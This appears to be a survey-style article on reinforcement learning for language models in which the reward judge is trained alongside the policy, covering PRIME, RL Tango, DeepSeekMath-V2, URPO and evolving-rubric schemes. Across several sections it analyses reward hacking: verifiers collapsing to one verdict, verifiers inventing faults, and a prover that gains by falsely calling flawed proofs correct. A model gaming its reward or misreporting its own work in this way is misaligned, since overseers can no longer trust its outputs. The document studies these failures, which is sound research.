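All four comparisons favour PRIME, which together is stronger evidence than any one alone. PRIME's average under RLOO was 36.8 at step 80, 36.5 at step 160 and 41.0 at step 240, so a lead of two or three points at a single checkpoint could easily be chance. Both RLOO policies scored 20.0 on the AIME 2024 benchmark, which has only 30 problems. When Cui and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts per problem, PRIME led 17.3 to 15.4 on AIME and 49.2 to 43.8 on AMC, another competition benchmark.

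PRIME reached the outcome-only run's training reward in 40% of the steps, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. This reward is the program's result, so the judge can't have inflated it. Each step took 680 seconds, compared with 531 for the outcome-only run, mostly because of the judge's update. That is 28% longer, though the paper's text says 24%. Even with slower steps, PRIME reached the same reward in about half the time.

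The September 2025 version of Cui and colleagues' paper repeats the February version's main results unchanged, including the doubtful average, and adds the timings and some longer runs. PRIME kept a lead of 3.7% over 800 steps, and it led by about 4.4% when the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt instead of 4. In another added experiment, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 18.8% accuracy after 96 steps of training with PRIME and 18.4% with VinePPO, which estimates values by sampling continuations. The training took 1.2 hours with PRIME and 13.9 hours with VinePPO.

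### What happens when the judge stops learning

To test the online updates, Cui and colleagues first trained a judge on about 500,000 answers from Llama and Qwen models. They then ran PRIME with this judge frozen and again with it updating. They measured the judge's accuracy by pairing right and wrong rollouts and checking whether it scored the right one higher.

The frozen judge's accuracy started high and gradually fell as the policy changed, while the updated judges became more accurate. As in Cooper, updating the specially trained judge also produced a better policy than keeping it frozen.

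More surprisingly, the judge that started as a copy of the fine-tuned model did best, well ahead of the specially trained judge even when both were updating. Cui and colleagues suspect that starting the policy and judge from the same model reduces the distribution shift, because such a judge has trained only on the policy's own answers. If they are right, first training the judge on half a million labelled answers from other models made it worse. The result agrees with *CroCo*'s finding that a model learns more from pairs of its own answers than from pairs of another model's.

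Judge size made little difference. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to averages of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8 on six mathematics benchmarks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger judges stayed reliable for longer during optimisation, but those judges were frozen and had to score answers unlike those in their training data. A judge that gets a fresh label for every surviving rollout doesn't need to generalise as far.

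Cui and colleagues also tried updating the judge first and then scoring the answers with the new weights. The judge's accuracy on those answers went up, but the policy's training reward stayed about the same. Some of the extra accuracy must come from the judge having just trained on the labels of those same answers. The policy already gets those labels through the outcome part of the advantage, so a judge that has learned them adds little.

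### Credit for tokens or a second score for the answer?

The judge's forecast could also serve as a baseline, like the value function in PPO. Cui and colleagues compared the two uses under REINFORCE, with no discounting. As a baseline, the forecast before token $t$ is subtracted from the program's result, so the advantage is $r_o - q_{t-1}$. As a reward, the judge contributes the sum of the remaining token rewards. That sum is the final total minus the total so far, so the advantage becomes

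$$r_o + r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1}$$

The two advantages differ only by $r_\phi(y)$, the judge's score for the whole answer. This score is the same for every token, so both advantages contain the same information about individual tokens.

Outcome rewards alone gave an average of 36.0. Using the forecast as a baseline gave 36.6, and using the judge as a reward gave 37.8. Cui and colleagues conclude that process reward models work better than value models. But the last two formulas differ only in the whole-answer score, so about two thirds of the small 1.8-point gain came from adding the judge's score for the whole answer, and only a third from the token-by-token forecast. Differences of about a point between single checkpoints are too noisy to settle whether PRIME works mainly by assigning credit to the right tokens, but they do give some reason to doubt it.

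The token rewards can also change which policy is best, because they add up to the judge's whole-answer score, $r_\phi(y)$, and a policy can earn more by raising that score. Cui and colleagues note that the token rewards have the form of *potential-based shaping*, a classic way to add intermediate rewards that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. That guarantee requires the added rewards to have the same total for every answer, but $r_\phi(y)$ varies between answers.

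$\beta$ limits how much the judge's score can add to an answer's total. A wrong mathematics answer can get a higher total than a right one only if the judge scores it more than 1 point higher, which at $\beta = 0.05$ requires a gap of more than 20 in summed log-ratio. If that happened and the answer's prompt passed the filter, the same step would also train the judge to score the wrong answer lower.

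### Does the judge learn wording instead of correctness?

Implicit judges may generalise worse than ordinary reward models. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, training both on the same general preference data, with the same loss and the same six starting models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The two differed only in how they computed the reward. The ordinary judge used a linear layer on the model's internal state, and the implicit one used the log-ratio.

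The implicit judges ranked paraphrased or translated test answers less accurately than the ordinary judges did, and they often did worse on the original answers too. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the implicit judges' reliance on particular tokens. A language model's next-token probabilities must add up to 1, so if training raises the probability of "Therefore" at some point in a solution, it must lower the probability of other tokens there, perhaps including "So". A solution that makes the same argument in different words can lose reward as a result. The ordinary judges avoid this trade-off because they score answers with a linear layer on the model's internal state, which gives similar scores to answers with similar internal states.

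Another possible explanation was that an implicit judge must learn to write correct answers in order to recognise them, which is harder than learning only to recognise them. Razin and colleagues rule this out with a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find: a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit judge told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary judge, but it never produced a valid route when used as a generator. This result also makes it less surprising that Yuan's strong judges had become weak solvers.

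How far the criticism applies to PRIME depends on how much the policy's answers change from one update to the next. Razin and colleagues trained their judges once and tested them on answers with a different surface form. PRIME's judge scores answers that a slightly older version of the policy might have written, and then trains on their labels. When the policy starts using a new phrasing, the judge may misjudge it for a few steps, but not for a whole run. Razin and colleagues also found that implicit judges did as well as or better than ordinary ones when the test shifted to mathematics or code.

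Still, they measured which of two whole answers scored higher, and PRIME also relies on the scores of individual tokens. A judge that tracks wording could wrongly give "Therefore" a low score and still rank the answers correctly. Cui and colleagues' accuracy curves also compare whole answers, so they wouldn't reveal this.

### How much of the stability comes from the answer key

Cui and colleagues write that online updates let PRIME work while "fundamentally mitigating reward hacking". Their experiments can't support a claim that strong, because every run they report included the program's result in the advantage, so the judge never supplied the whole reward. Even with a frozen judge, the policy ended up weaker but didn't collapse as it did in Cooper, where the judge was the only source of reward. The most likely explanation is that the program's check against the answer key kept the policy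 from collapsing as the judge got worse.

A fairer reading is that the program keeps training stable and the judge makes it faster. The runs that used only outcome rewards support this, since they improved steadily without a judge. This is also to be expected, because the judge's labels are the same results that the policy already receives. The judge therefore adds no new information about which answers are right. It can only spread the existing information across tokens and carry it from one problem to another.

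The labels were also unusually clean. Cui and colleagues removed proof questions, because programs can't easily check them, and had strong mathematics models attempt each remaining problem five times. They kept only the problems on which the attempts agreed with one another and with the answer key. An answer key with more errors would push the policy and the judge in the same wrong direction at the same time.

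Even with a perfect answer key, a solution with two errors that cancel is labelled 1 because its final answer matches, and the judge learns to raise its score for both errors. Solutions that make only one of the errors end in the wrong answer and teach the judge to lower its score for that error. Whether the judge ends up penalising the errors depends on how often the policy writes each kind of solution.

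The accuracy filter causes a different problem late in training. When Cui and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and applied PRIME directly to the base model, it learned much faster at first but levelled off after about 50 steps. They suggest that its answers had become too similar. If so, the filter would have left both models with fewer and fewer problems to train on.

### Agents that act over many steps

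An agent that shops on a website may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so the case for rewarding individual steps is even stronger. Sampling continuations from each step is often impractical because the website would have to be restored to the same state every time.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the implicit judge to this setting in a scheme called iStar, which alternates between training the judge and training the policy. The judge learns from pairs of whole episodes with a DPO loss, and its log-ratio over each action is the reward for that step. The policy trains on an advantage for each step combined with an advantage for the whole episode, much as PRIME combines the judge's rewards with the checker's. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes each pair as one successful and one failed episode.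 It lists iStar's main benefit as needing neither a value function nor repeated runs of the environment.

During training, iStar's rewards for single steps and for whole episodes both rose, and the agent needed fewer steps to succeed. The rise in episode reward is better evidence that the agent improved, because the step rewards are the judge's own scores. But the episode reward is only as reliable as its source, which may be the website's record of the order or another language model's rating.

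Labels for episodes can also be finer than success or failure. *AgentRM* (2025) trains an implicit judge on 16 episodes per task, each labeled with the progress rate that the environment reports. An agent that completes three of five subgoals might get a label of 0.6. Because these labels are fractions, *AgentRM* replaces the cross-entropy loss with squared error.

Environments add a difficulty that mathematics problems don't have. When a model writes a solution, the next state is always the text so far plus the new token. A search engine may return different pages for the same query. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that in such environments the implicit reward picks up extra terms that don't cancel. It looks at the log-ratio between a model after reinforcement learning and the same model before it. For the best policy under a KL penalty, the standard relation for an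 action $a$ in a state $s$ is

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$$

where $V$ is the value of a state and $s'$ is the state that follows. If each action has only one possible result, the expected value of the next state is its actual value, and it cancels against the $-V(s')$ in the next step's equation. Added up over an episode, the log-ratios then equal the total reward, apart from a constant. If the result is partly random, each step leaves behind the difference between the value the agent could expect and the value it got.

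A judge trained on episode outcomes can't always tell a success from a failure. Suppose two episodes contain exactly the same actions and pages, and both end with a click on "buy", but the order goes through in one and the last item has just sold out in the other. The judge's score depends only on the probabilities of the actions, so both episodes get the same score, although one is labeled 1 and the other 0. More training can't separate them. At best, the judge can learn how often that click succeeds, which is arguably the right reward for the click, since the agent had no control over the stock.

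## How is a judge that reasons in text trained beside the policy?

PRIME's implicit judge computes its scores directly from token probabilities, so it can't reason about a solution before scoring it. A verifier that reasons in text reads the problem and the policy's solution, writes an analysis, and then gives a verdict.

A verifier that reasons in text can learn by reinforcement learning, as the policy does. Suppose the policy's solution ends in the wrong number, and the verifier writes five analyses of it. Three end in "incorrect" and two in "correct". Checked against the answer key, the first three get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of 0.82 and −1.22. The update makes the whole text of the first three analyses more likely, including reasoning that nobody has checked. If analyses that recompute each line reach the right verdict more often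 than analyses that skim, the verifier should gradually learn to recompute.

### One verifier step for every three policy steps

*RL Tango* (2025) applies this idea to mathematics with two separate models. The policy starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned to write solutions in marked steps. The verifier starts from Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that is weaker at mathematics but can read longer texts. The verifier first trains alone for 40 training steps to learn the output format and reach reasonable accuracy. The two models then alternate, with three training steps for the policy followed by one for the verifier.

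The verifier judges each step of a solution and then the solution as a whole. It receives a reward of 1 if its overall verdict agrees with the reference answer, and up to 0.8 more for following the format, which requires a reasoned judgement for every step. The training data provides a reference answer for each of the 455,000 problems but no labels for individual steps.

Most of the policy's early solutions are wrong, so a verifier that always answers "incorrect" is usually right. Tango's verifier quickly collapsed to that answer when trained with ordinary GRPO. The collapse is hard to reverse because analyses that all end in "incorrect" earn the same reward, apart from any reward for format, so the verifier learns nothing about verdicts even when the solution is right.

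Tango weights each solution by one over the square root of the number of solutions in its class (right or wrong). With 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, each right solution counts three times as much as each wrong one. The wrong solutions then have three times the total weight of the right ones, instead of nine times.

### How the step judgements reach the policy

The policy earns 1 or 0 from the answer key. In a solution with $K$ steps, each step also earns $1/K$ if the verifier marks it correct and $-1/K$ if not. Tango normalises these step rewards across all the solutions to the same problem, then adds up the normalised rewards from the current step to the end. The advantage of token $t$ in solution $i$ is

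$$A_t^i = (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{out}}^i + \alpha\,A_{\text{step},t}^i$$

where $A_{\text{out}}$ comes from the answer key. With GRPO, $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001.

Take a group of two four-step solutions, one right and one wrong. The verifier approves every step of the right one and rejects the last two steps of the wrong one. After normalisation, an approved step is worth 0.58 and a rejected step −1.73. The tokens of the wrong solution then get these advantages at the start of training:

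| Step | Verifier's judgement | From the answer key | From the verifier | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Correct | −0.90 | −0.23 | −1.13 |
| 2 | Correct | −0.90 | −0.29 | −1.19 |
| 3 | Incorrect | −0.90 | −0.35 | −1.25 |
| 4 | Incorrect | −0.90 | −0.17 | −1.07 |

The penalty is largest at the first faulty step. As in PRIME, some of it also falls on the correct steps before the fault.

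The verifier's influence grows with the number of steps. *RL Tango* divides the rewards by the number of steps, $K$, to remove bias toward a particular number of steps, but the normalisation cancels this division when all the solutions in a group have the same number of steps. With 16 steps per solution and the same proportion rejected, the verifier would contribute −1.39 at the first faulty step, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.90 from the answer key. The verifier can therefore outweigh the key early in training. *RL Tango* reduces the verifier's influence over the course of training because of the risk of reward hacking, so by the end the policy trains almost entirely on the key.

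It also argues that sampling the verifier's judgements at random makes them harder to exploit, but this is doubtful because the policy learns from the average reward. If the verifier approves a certain kind of faulty step eight times in ten, the step still receives an average reward of $0.6/K$.

### What Tango gained

Tango improved the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by more than nine points under each of three algorithms:

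| Algorithm, 200 policy steps | Answer key only | With Tango |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 46.1 |
| RLOO | 37.2 | 46.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.1 | 46.9 |

The average gain on four benchmarks outside mathematics was between 3.5 and 4.6 points. Some of the mathematics tests are small, and the most striking result, a doubling of accuracy on AIME 2025 with GRPO, is a rise from three solved problems to six. But luck on small tests can't explain the whole gain, because accuracy also rose by about seven points on both MATH500 and OlympiadBench, which are much larger.

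With Tango, the policy took 60 steps to match what plain GRPO reached in 200. The saving in computation is smaller, because the verifier trains for 40 warm-up steps and then 20 more alongside the policy, and writes an analysis of every solution.

The comparison with PRIME is less convincing. *RL Tango* reproduced PRIME and measured an average of 44.8, compared with 49.5 for Tango after 300 steps. Of the 4.7-point difference, 4.0 points come from Tango solving three more problems on AIME 2025 and four more on AMC 2023. So few problems are weak evidence that a judge does better by reasoning in text than by scoring tokens.

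The verifier learned to locate errors without being trained on step labels. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions with annotated errors, it averaged 43.9, slightly above the 42.1 of Skywork-PRM-7B, the next-best process reward model of its size. The verifier scored much higher than Skywork-PRM-7B on the two hardest parts of the benchmark and lower on the two easier ones.

*RL Tango* used a toy task with 1.5-billion-parameter models to test whether the verifier has to keep training. The policy had to join the last letters of a list of words, so a program could check every step. Training both models together produced the best policy. When the verifier was frozen, the policy made no progress for 20 steps and finished below a policy trained without any verifier. The verifier also soon stopped improving when the policy was frozen.

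However, the frozen verifier had been fine-tuned for only a few dozen steps, mainly to learn the format. The experiment shows that a bad judge can be worse than none, but not what would happen with a verifier that was fully trained before it was frozen. The closest result is from Cui and colleagues, who froze a well-trained judge in PRIME and saw its accuracy fall as the policy changed.

### Right verdicts for invented reasons

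A reward for verdicts can't teach a verifier to give sound reasons, as one of the worked examples in *RL Tango* illustrates. The problem is to find how many integers $n$ make a certain expression in $\log n$ a real number. The policy answered 1,000, but the right answer is 901. The verifier's overall verdict of "incorrect" was right, but two of its objections were wrong. It objected that an integer can't lie between 0 and 1, although the solution was discussing $\log n$ at that point, not $n$. It also objected to counting $n = 1$, which does belong in the answer.

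The company DeepSeek tried to prevent such inventions in a model that writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with scores from mathematicians. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked the mathematicians to score a random sample of the proofs. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0.

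The verifier writes an analysis and then its own score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, it earns

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that it follows the required format. With this reward alone, a verifier can earn full marks on a flawed proof by giving the right score and making up the flaws.

Experts therefore also rated the verifier's analyses on whether the faults it reported existed and justified its score. Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier* on these ratings and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's output. A verifier that gave the right score but invented faults could then receive no reward.

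On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier's output was also part of the reward, so this was a rise in proxy reward. Expert ratings of the new analyses would have been better evidence of their quality.

### Rewarding a prover for admitting mistakes

The verifier then serves as the judge for a policy that writes proofs, called the prover. When Shao and colleagues asked the model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

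$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the prover's score for its own proof, and $m$ is the quality of the self-assessment as rated by the verifier, which by this stage can also do the meta-verifier's job. If $m$ is 1, the rewards are as follows:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
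| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that can't repair a flaw earns more by reporting it only if the verifier is likely to find it. If the verifier gives a worthless proof a 1 with probability $q$ and a 0 otherwise, and $m$ stays at 1, claiming that the proof is correct earns $q$ on average, while admitting that it is worthless earns $0.24(1-q) + 0.76q$. Admission earns more only when $q$ is below one half. If the verifier starts to miss the prover's errors more often than that, false claims earn more, so the verifier has to improve as the prover does.

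### More computation in place of experts

DeepSeekMath-V2 trains in rounds. Each round trains the verifier first, then starts the prover from the verifier's weights and trains it to write proofs. The next verifier starts from a model that combines both abilities, and it needs labels for the new proofs. Expert labelling became slower as the problems got harder and the errors subtler. At first, Shao and colleagues gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to review. They then automated the whole process:

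1. The verifier writes $n$ separate analyses of a proof.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the model makes $m$ further assessments of whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
3. If at least $k$ confirmed analyses give the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are dropped.

Suppose the verifier detects a particular flaw in one reading out of ten. With 32 independent readings, $k = 2$ and a reliable second check, the proof is labelled flawed 84% of the time, dropped or sent to experts 12% of the time, and wrongly labelled correct 3% of the time. A single reading would miss the flaw 90% of the time. The labels therefore contain information that the verifier's ordinary verdicts lack. But if the verifier never detects some kind of error, all 32 readings miss it, and the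 next verifier is trained to accept proofs with that error as correct.

The judge produces these labels itself. In the last two rounds, they replaced expert labels for all new proofs. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figure.

The contest results are stronger evidence, because experts marked the proofs. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computation, keeping 64 proofs per problem, analysing each one 64 times, and revising them for up to 16 rounds. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses. On the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own work. These results are good evidence that the verifier was accurate after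 the automated rounds, though they cover only 24 problems.

On 91 easier problems, the model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its own verifier graded those proofs. Shao and colleagues report no run with a frozen verifier and none without the automated labels, so it is unclear how much the later updates contributed.

### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Kimi K2 (2025), a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses its judge on tasks such as writing a research report, which have no broadly agreed standard like the one mathematicians have for a valid proof. K2 compares its own answers in pairs against written criteria, and the resulting ranking supplies the reward.

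K2 first learns to judge through fine-tuning on preference data. During reinforcement learning, its developers keep updating the critic with rollouts from tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The outside labels in this phase are therefore answer keys and test results. The developers do not say what proportion of the tasks can be checked this way. The critic also provides the reward for research reports, even though its updates in this phase come only from checkable tasks.

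Some of what the critic learns from mathematics problems should transfer to judging reports. A critic that has learned to recompute sums can detect a wrong total, but this training won't teach it to detect when a report omits the most important objection. The corrections might even do harm, since a critic that learns to ignore everything except the final answer would be a poor judge of writing.

A direct test would take two copies of the same critic, refresh only one on checkable tasks, and compare both copies' judgements of essays and reports with people's. The Kimi team describes the refreshed critic as one part of a larger system and does not isolate its effect. We can't measure that effect from K2's overall performance either, because too many other things influence that performance.

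### One model in both roles

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. Its method trains one set of weights to answer and to judge, using equal parts of three kinds of data.

The first kind is mathematics and programming problems that a program can check. The second is sets of answers already ranked by people or other AI models. URPO's model scores each answer in the set, and its reward is Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between two rankings:

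$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four answers form six pairs, so a ranking with one pair the wrong way round earns 4/6, or 0.67.

The third kind of data is open-ended instructions. The model writes eight answers, scores them all in a single response, and trains on its own scores. The other two thirds of the data carry outside labels, either checks or rankings. Lu and colleagues leave out the open-ended third for the first 100 steps so that the model learns to judge before it relies on its own scores.

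Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and averaged 35.66 on mathematics. A policy trained with a separate frozen judge that also writes out its scores got 42.24 and 32.66. Two other starting models gained as much or more in instruction following, but in mathematics one gained a point and the other lost a fraction of a point.

Lu and colleagues also report that the model became a better judge than the separate one it replaced, with 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two answers. The scores by category give a more complicated picture:

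| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 65.64 | 46.60 | 65.81 | 50.84 | 57.22 |
| Checkable and open-ended | 76.40 | 48.90 | 61.35 | 62.91 | 62.39 |
| Rankings only (separate judge) | 96.65 | 63.82 | 86.89 | 86.84 | 83.55 |
| Rankings and open-ended | 93.16 | 71.71 | 88.65 | 85.30 | 84.70 |
| Rankings and checkable | 94.69 | 73.68 | 87.36 | 84.88 | 85.15 |

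The model that scored 85.15 trained without open-ended instructions, so it never trained on scores it had assigned. Its result therefore can't show that a model becomes a better judge by judging its own answers. Lu and colleagues give no RewardBench score for the model trained on the main mixture of all three kinds.

They attribute the improvement to the checkable problems because they think reasoning skill carries over to judging. But almost all of the improvement over the separate judge is in the Chat Hard category, where the score rose by 9.9 points. The model trained on rankings and open-ended instructions, without checkable problems, gained 7.9 points there. In the Reasoning category, where mathematics seems most likely to help, the score was 2 points lower with checkable problems added.

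The second row is the most informative for the question that Kimi K2 raises. Trained without rankings, the model improved on the starting model by 5 points, compared with 27 when rankings replaced the checkable problems. Most of the 5-point gain came from Chat and Reasoning, while Chat Hard barely changed and Safety got worse. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model needs preference data before it can usefully judge itself. The test doesn't quite match K2's design, because URPO's model solved the checkable problems but never practised judging solutions to them, and K2's critic started with preference data. Still, the result suggests that checkable tasks can't replace labels on the kind of answer the judge will score.

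### Learning to answer by learning to verify

When one model has both roles, training in one may also improve the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested an extreme case in which the model earned no reward for solving problems. (This is a different team from the one that wrote *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*.)

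The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program labels each one right or wrong by comparing its answer with the reference. The model then reads one of its own solutions and earns a reward if it classifies the solution correctly. To prevent the kind of collapse that Tango's verifier suffered, Chen and colleagues use equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and drop problems that the model never solves.

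They compared this with ordinary training on solving, and with a schedule that alternates between the two. These are the average accuracies in solving problems from six benchmarks:

| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Trained to solve | Trained to verify | Alternating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

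Models that were trained only to verify solutions could solve problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and their own solutions were much shorter. At 7 billion parameters, their solutions averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 for the models trained to solve problems.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained to verify notices its own mistakes as it writes. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions and asked each model to continue from there. The model trained to verify reached the right answer more often than either the original model or the one trained to solve.

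The table doesn't include the untrained models, so it can't show how much either kind of training helped. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues took a majority vote over the smallest model's answers on MATH500. Training to verify raised the vote's accuracy from 52.2% to 55.2%, and training to solve raised it to 54.2%.

*RL Tango* lists an accuracy of 75.5% on MATH500 for the largest model before training. Chen and colleagues measured 74.7% after training to verify and 70.9% after training to solve. The two teams sampled answers differently, but if the figures are even roughly comparable, training to solve made the model worse on this benchmark, so matching its accuracy would be a less impressive result. On AIME 2024, accuracy after either kind of training was well above the untrained figure, so both probably did help on harder problems.

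Training to solve problems improved verification much less than training to verify did, at least in small models. When the models judged solutions written by another model, the smallest one improved from 45.6% to 62.3% after training to verify, but only to 46.0% after training to solve. The difference almost disappeared at 7 billion parameters, where the model improved from 64.5% to 69.5% after training to verify and to 68.8% after training to solve. The benefit of training separately for verification may therefore shrink in larger models, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

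Training on both objectives in the same step gave averages of 21.1, 28.5 and 37.2, lower than alternating between them at every size. In all these runs, the rewards for solving came from the answer key, so the policy could not increase them by misleading its own verifier.

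## What happens when the judge's written criteria change with the policy?

Kimi K2's developers update the model that applies the written criteria. Developers can instead freeze that model and rewrite the criteria, which also changes the reward.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, give an example rubric for a diabetic who asks how to store insulin. An answer earns 10 points for correct advice on refrigeration and 7 for a warning about heat and sunlight, and it loses 10 for saying that insulin can be frozen. A language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Let $z_k$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's points. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, divide the total by the positive points to get the reward:

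$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

An answer that gives both pieces of advice scores 17/17, or 1, if it avoids the error, and 7/17, or 0.41, if it says that insulin can be frozen. The method doesn't need an answer key, so it suits medical advice, essays and film scripts. Anyone can also read the criteria to see what the judge rewards.

### When every answer passes

Suppose the policy writes four answers, A to D, to the insulin question. For simplicity, the rubric gives one point each for saying to refrigerate unopened insulin, saying never to freeze it, and mentioning sunlight. All four answers earn the first two points, but D doesn't mention sunlight. The first two criteria are *saturated*, meaning they add the same amount to every score and so cancel when GRPO subtracts the group mean. A developer then replaces the refrigeration criterion with one that requires the storage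 time for each type of insulin, which only A and B give.

| Answer | Refrigerate | Never freeze | Avoid sunlight | Advantage before | Storage times (replaces "refrigerate") | Advantage after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.58 | Yes | 0.90 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.58 | Yes | 0.90 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.58 | No | −0.30 |
| D | Yes | Yes | No | −1.73 | No | −1.51 |

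Before the replacement, the policy could learn only to mention sunlight, but afterwards it can also learn to give storage times. If D had mentioned sunlight too, all four advantages would have been zero under the old rubric.

Saturation also gives the remaining criteria more influence than their share of the points. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so when only one criterion separates the answers, the update is just as large whether that criterion is worth one point in three or one in a hundred.

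Replacing a saturated criterion has a drawback, though. The criterion gives no gradient while every answer passes, but it would separate the answers again as soon as one failed. Once it is replaced, the policy can stop mentioning the fridge without losing any reward.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen et al.) measured how often saturation happens. In 24.5% of about 32,700 groups from the training run, all eight answers got the same score. In 95.5% of those tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, so very few ties came from criteria that were too hard. The criteria may have been too easy, or the judge, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, may have been too lenient.

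### Four ways to rewrite the criteria

Four schemes from 2026 are meant to keep the criteria informative while the policy trains. EvoRubric (Alibaba, May) and EvoRubrics (Peking University, June) are separate projects despite their similar names. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and Chen and colleagues' scheme both appeared in October. In all four, the model that applies the criteria stays frozen.

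| Scheme | What changes during training | What earns the criteria writer a reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ding and colleagues | The policy and a separate writer, at every step | Spread of scores, variety of criteria, similarity to expert criteria, and improvement in answers revised with its criteria |
| Guan and colleagues | One model in both roles, and a pool of up to 10 criteria per question | Share of criteria that are valid, share that separate answers, and agreement with other sets of criteria |
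| Tian and colleagues | The policy, and up to three saturated criteria at a time | Nothing, because the writer is a prompted GPT-5.4 that doesn't train |
| Chen and colleagues | One model in both roles, in alternating phases | Separating two stored answers in the order that the old criteria put them |

Ding's criteria writer receives only the question, so it can adapt to the policy only through changes in its weights. At each step it writes four sets of criteria, the policy writes four answers, and the judge scores all 16 combinations. Each answer's reward is its average score across the four sets. Training took 78% longer than with fixed criteria, mainly because of the extra judging.

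In Guan's scheme, the writer also reads the policy's eight current answers. For the insulin question, one answer gave a longer storage time for a particular type of insulin, so the writer added a criterion worth 7 points for such detail. The policy's reward adds a score from the changing criteria to a score from base criteria that never change, so the policy still loses reward if it drops a basic requirement. The writer produces four sets of criteria for each question. The set whose scores agree best with those of the other sets goes into the pool, and criteria leave the pool once they saturate.

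Tian and colleagues train their policy to write video scripts. A criterion can be replaced only when all eight current scripts get full marks on it. GPT-5.4 then compares the scripts and writes a new criterion worth the same number of points. Before the policy updates, the judge scores the same eight scripts on the new criterion and keeps their scores on the other criteria. A criterion that every script fails stays, since it may describe something the policy hasn't learned yet.

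The reward therefore always runs from 0 to 1, but its average drops when a criterion changes. In the best version, the average score on the replaced criteria fell from 1 to 0.82 for the same scripts. Tian and colleagues report that later scripts still largely satisfied the old requirements.

From each group that goes to the writer because its scores barely differ, Chen and colleagues store the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. If $m_{\text{old}}$ is the gap between their old scores and $m_{\text{new}}$ is the gap under a new set of criteria, the writer earns

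$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\ 0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

If the old gap is 0.02, a new set gets the full reward of 1 when it puts the first answer at least 0.05 ahead, and −1 when it puts that answer 0.05 behind.

### Gains over fixed criteria

In their main tests, all four schemes beat training on fixed criteria. The scales differ between rows, so results can only be compared within a row.

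| Scheme and policy size | Author of the fixed criteria | Test and scorer | Fixed | Changing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ding, 4 billion | Medical experts | HealthBench Hard, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.75 | 36.64 |
| Ding, 8 billion | Medical experts | HealthBench Hard, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.33 | 42.27 |
| Guan, 8 billion | The untrained policy | Five benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.90 | 56.28 |
| Guan, 14 billion | The untrained policy | Five benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.05 | 61.13 |
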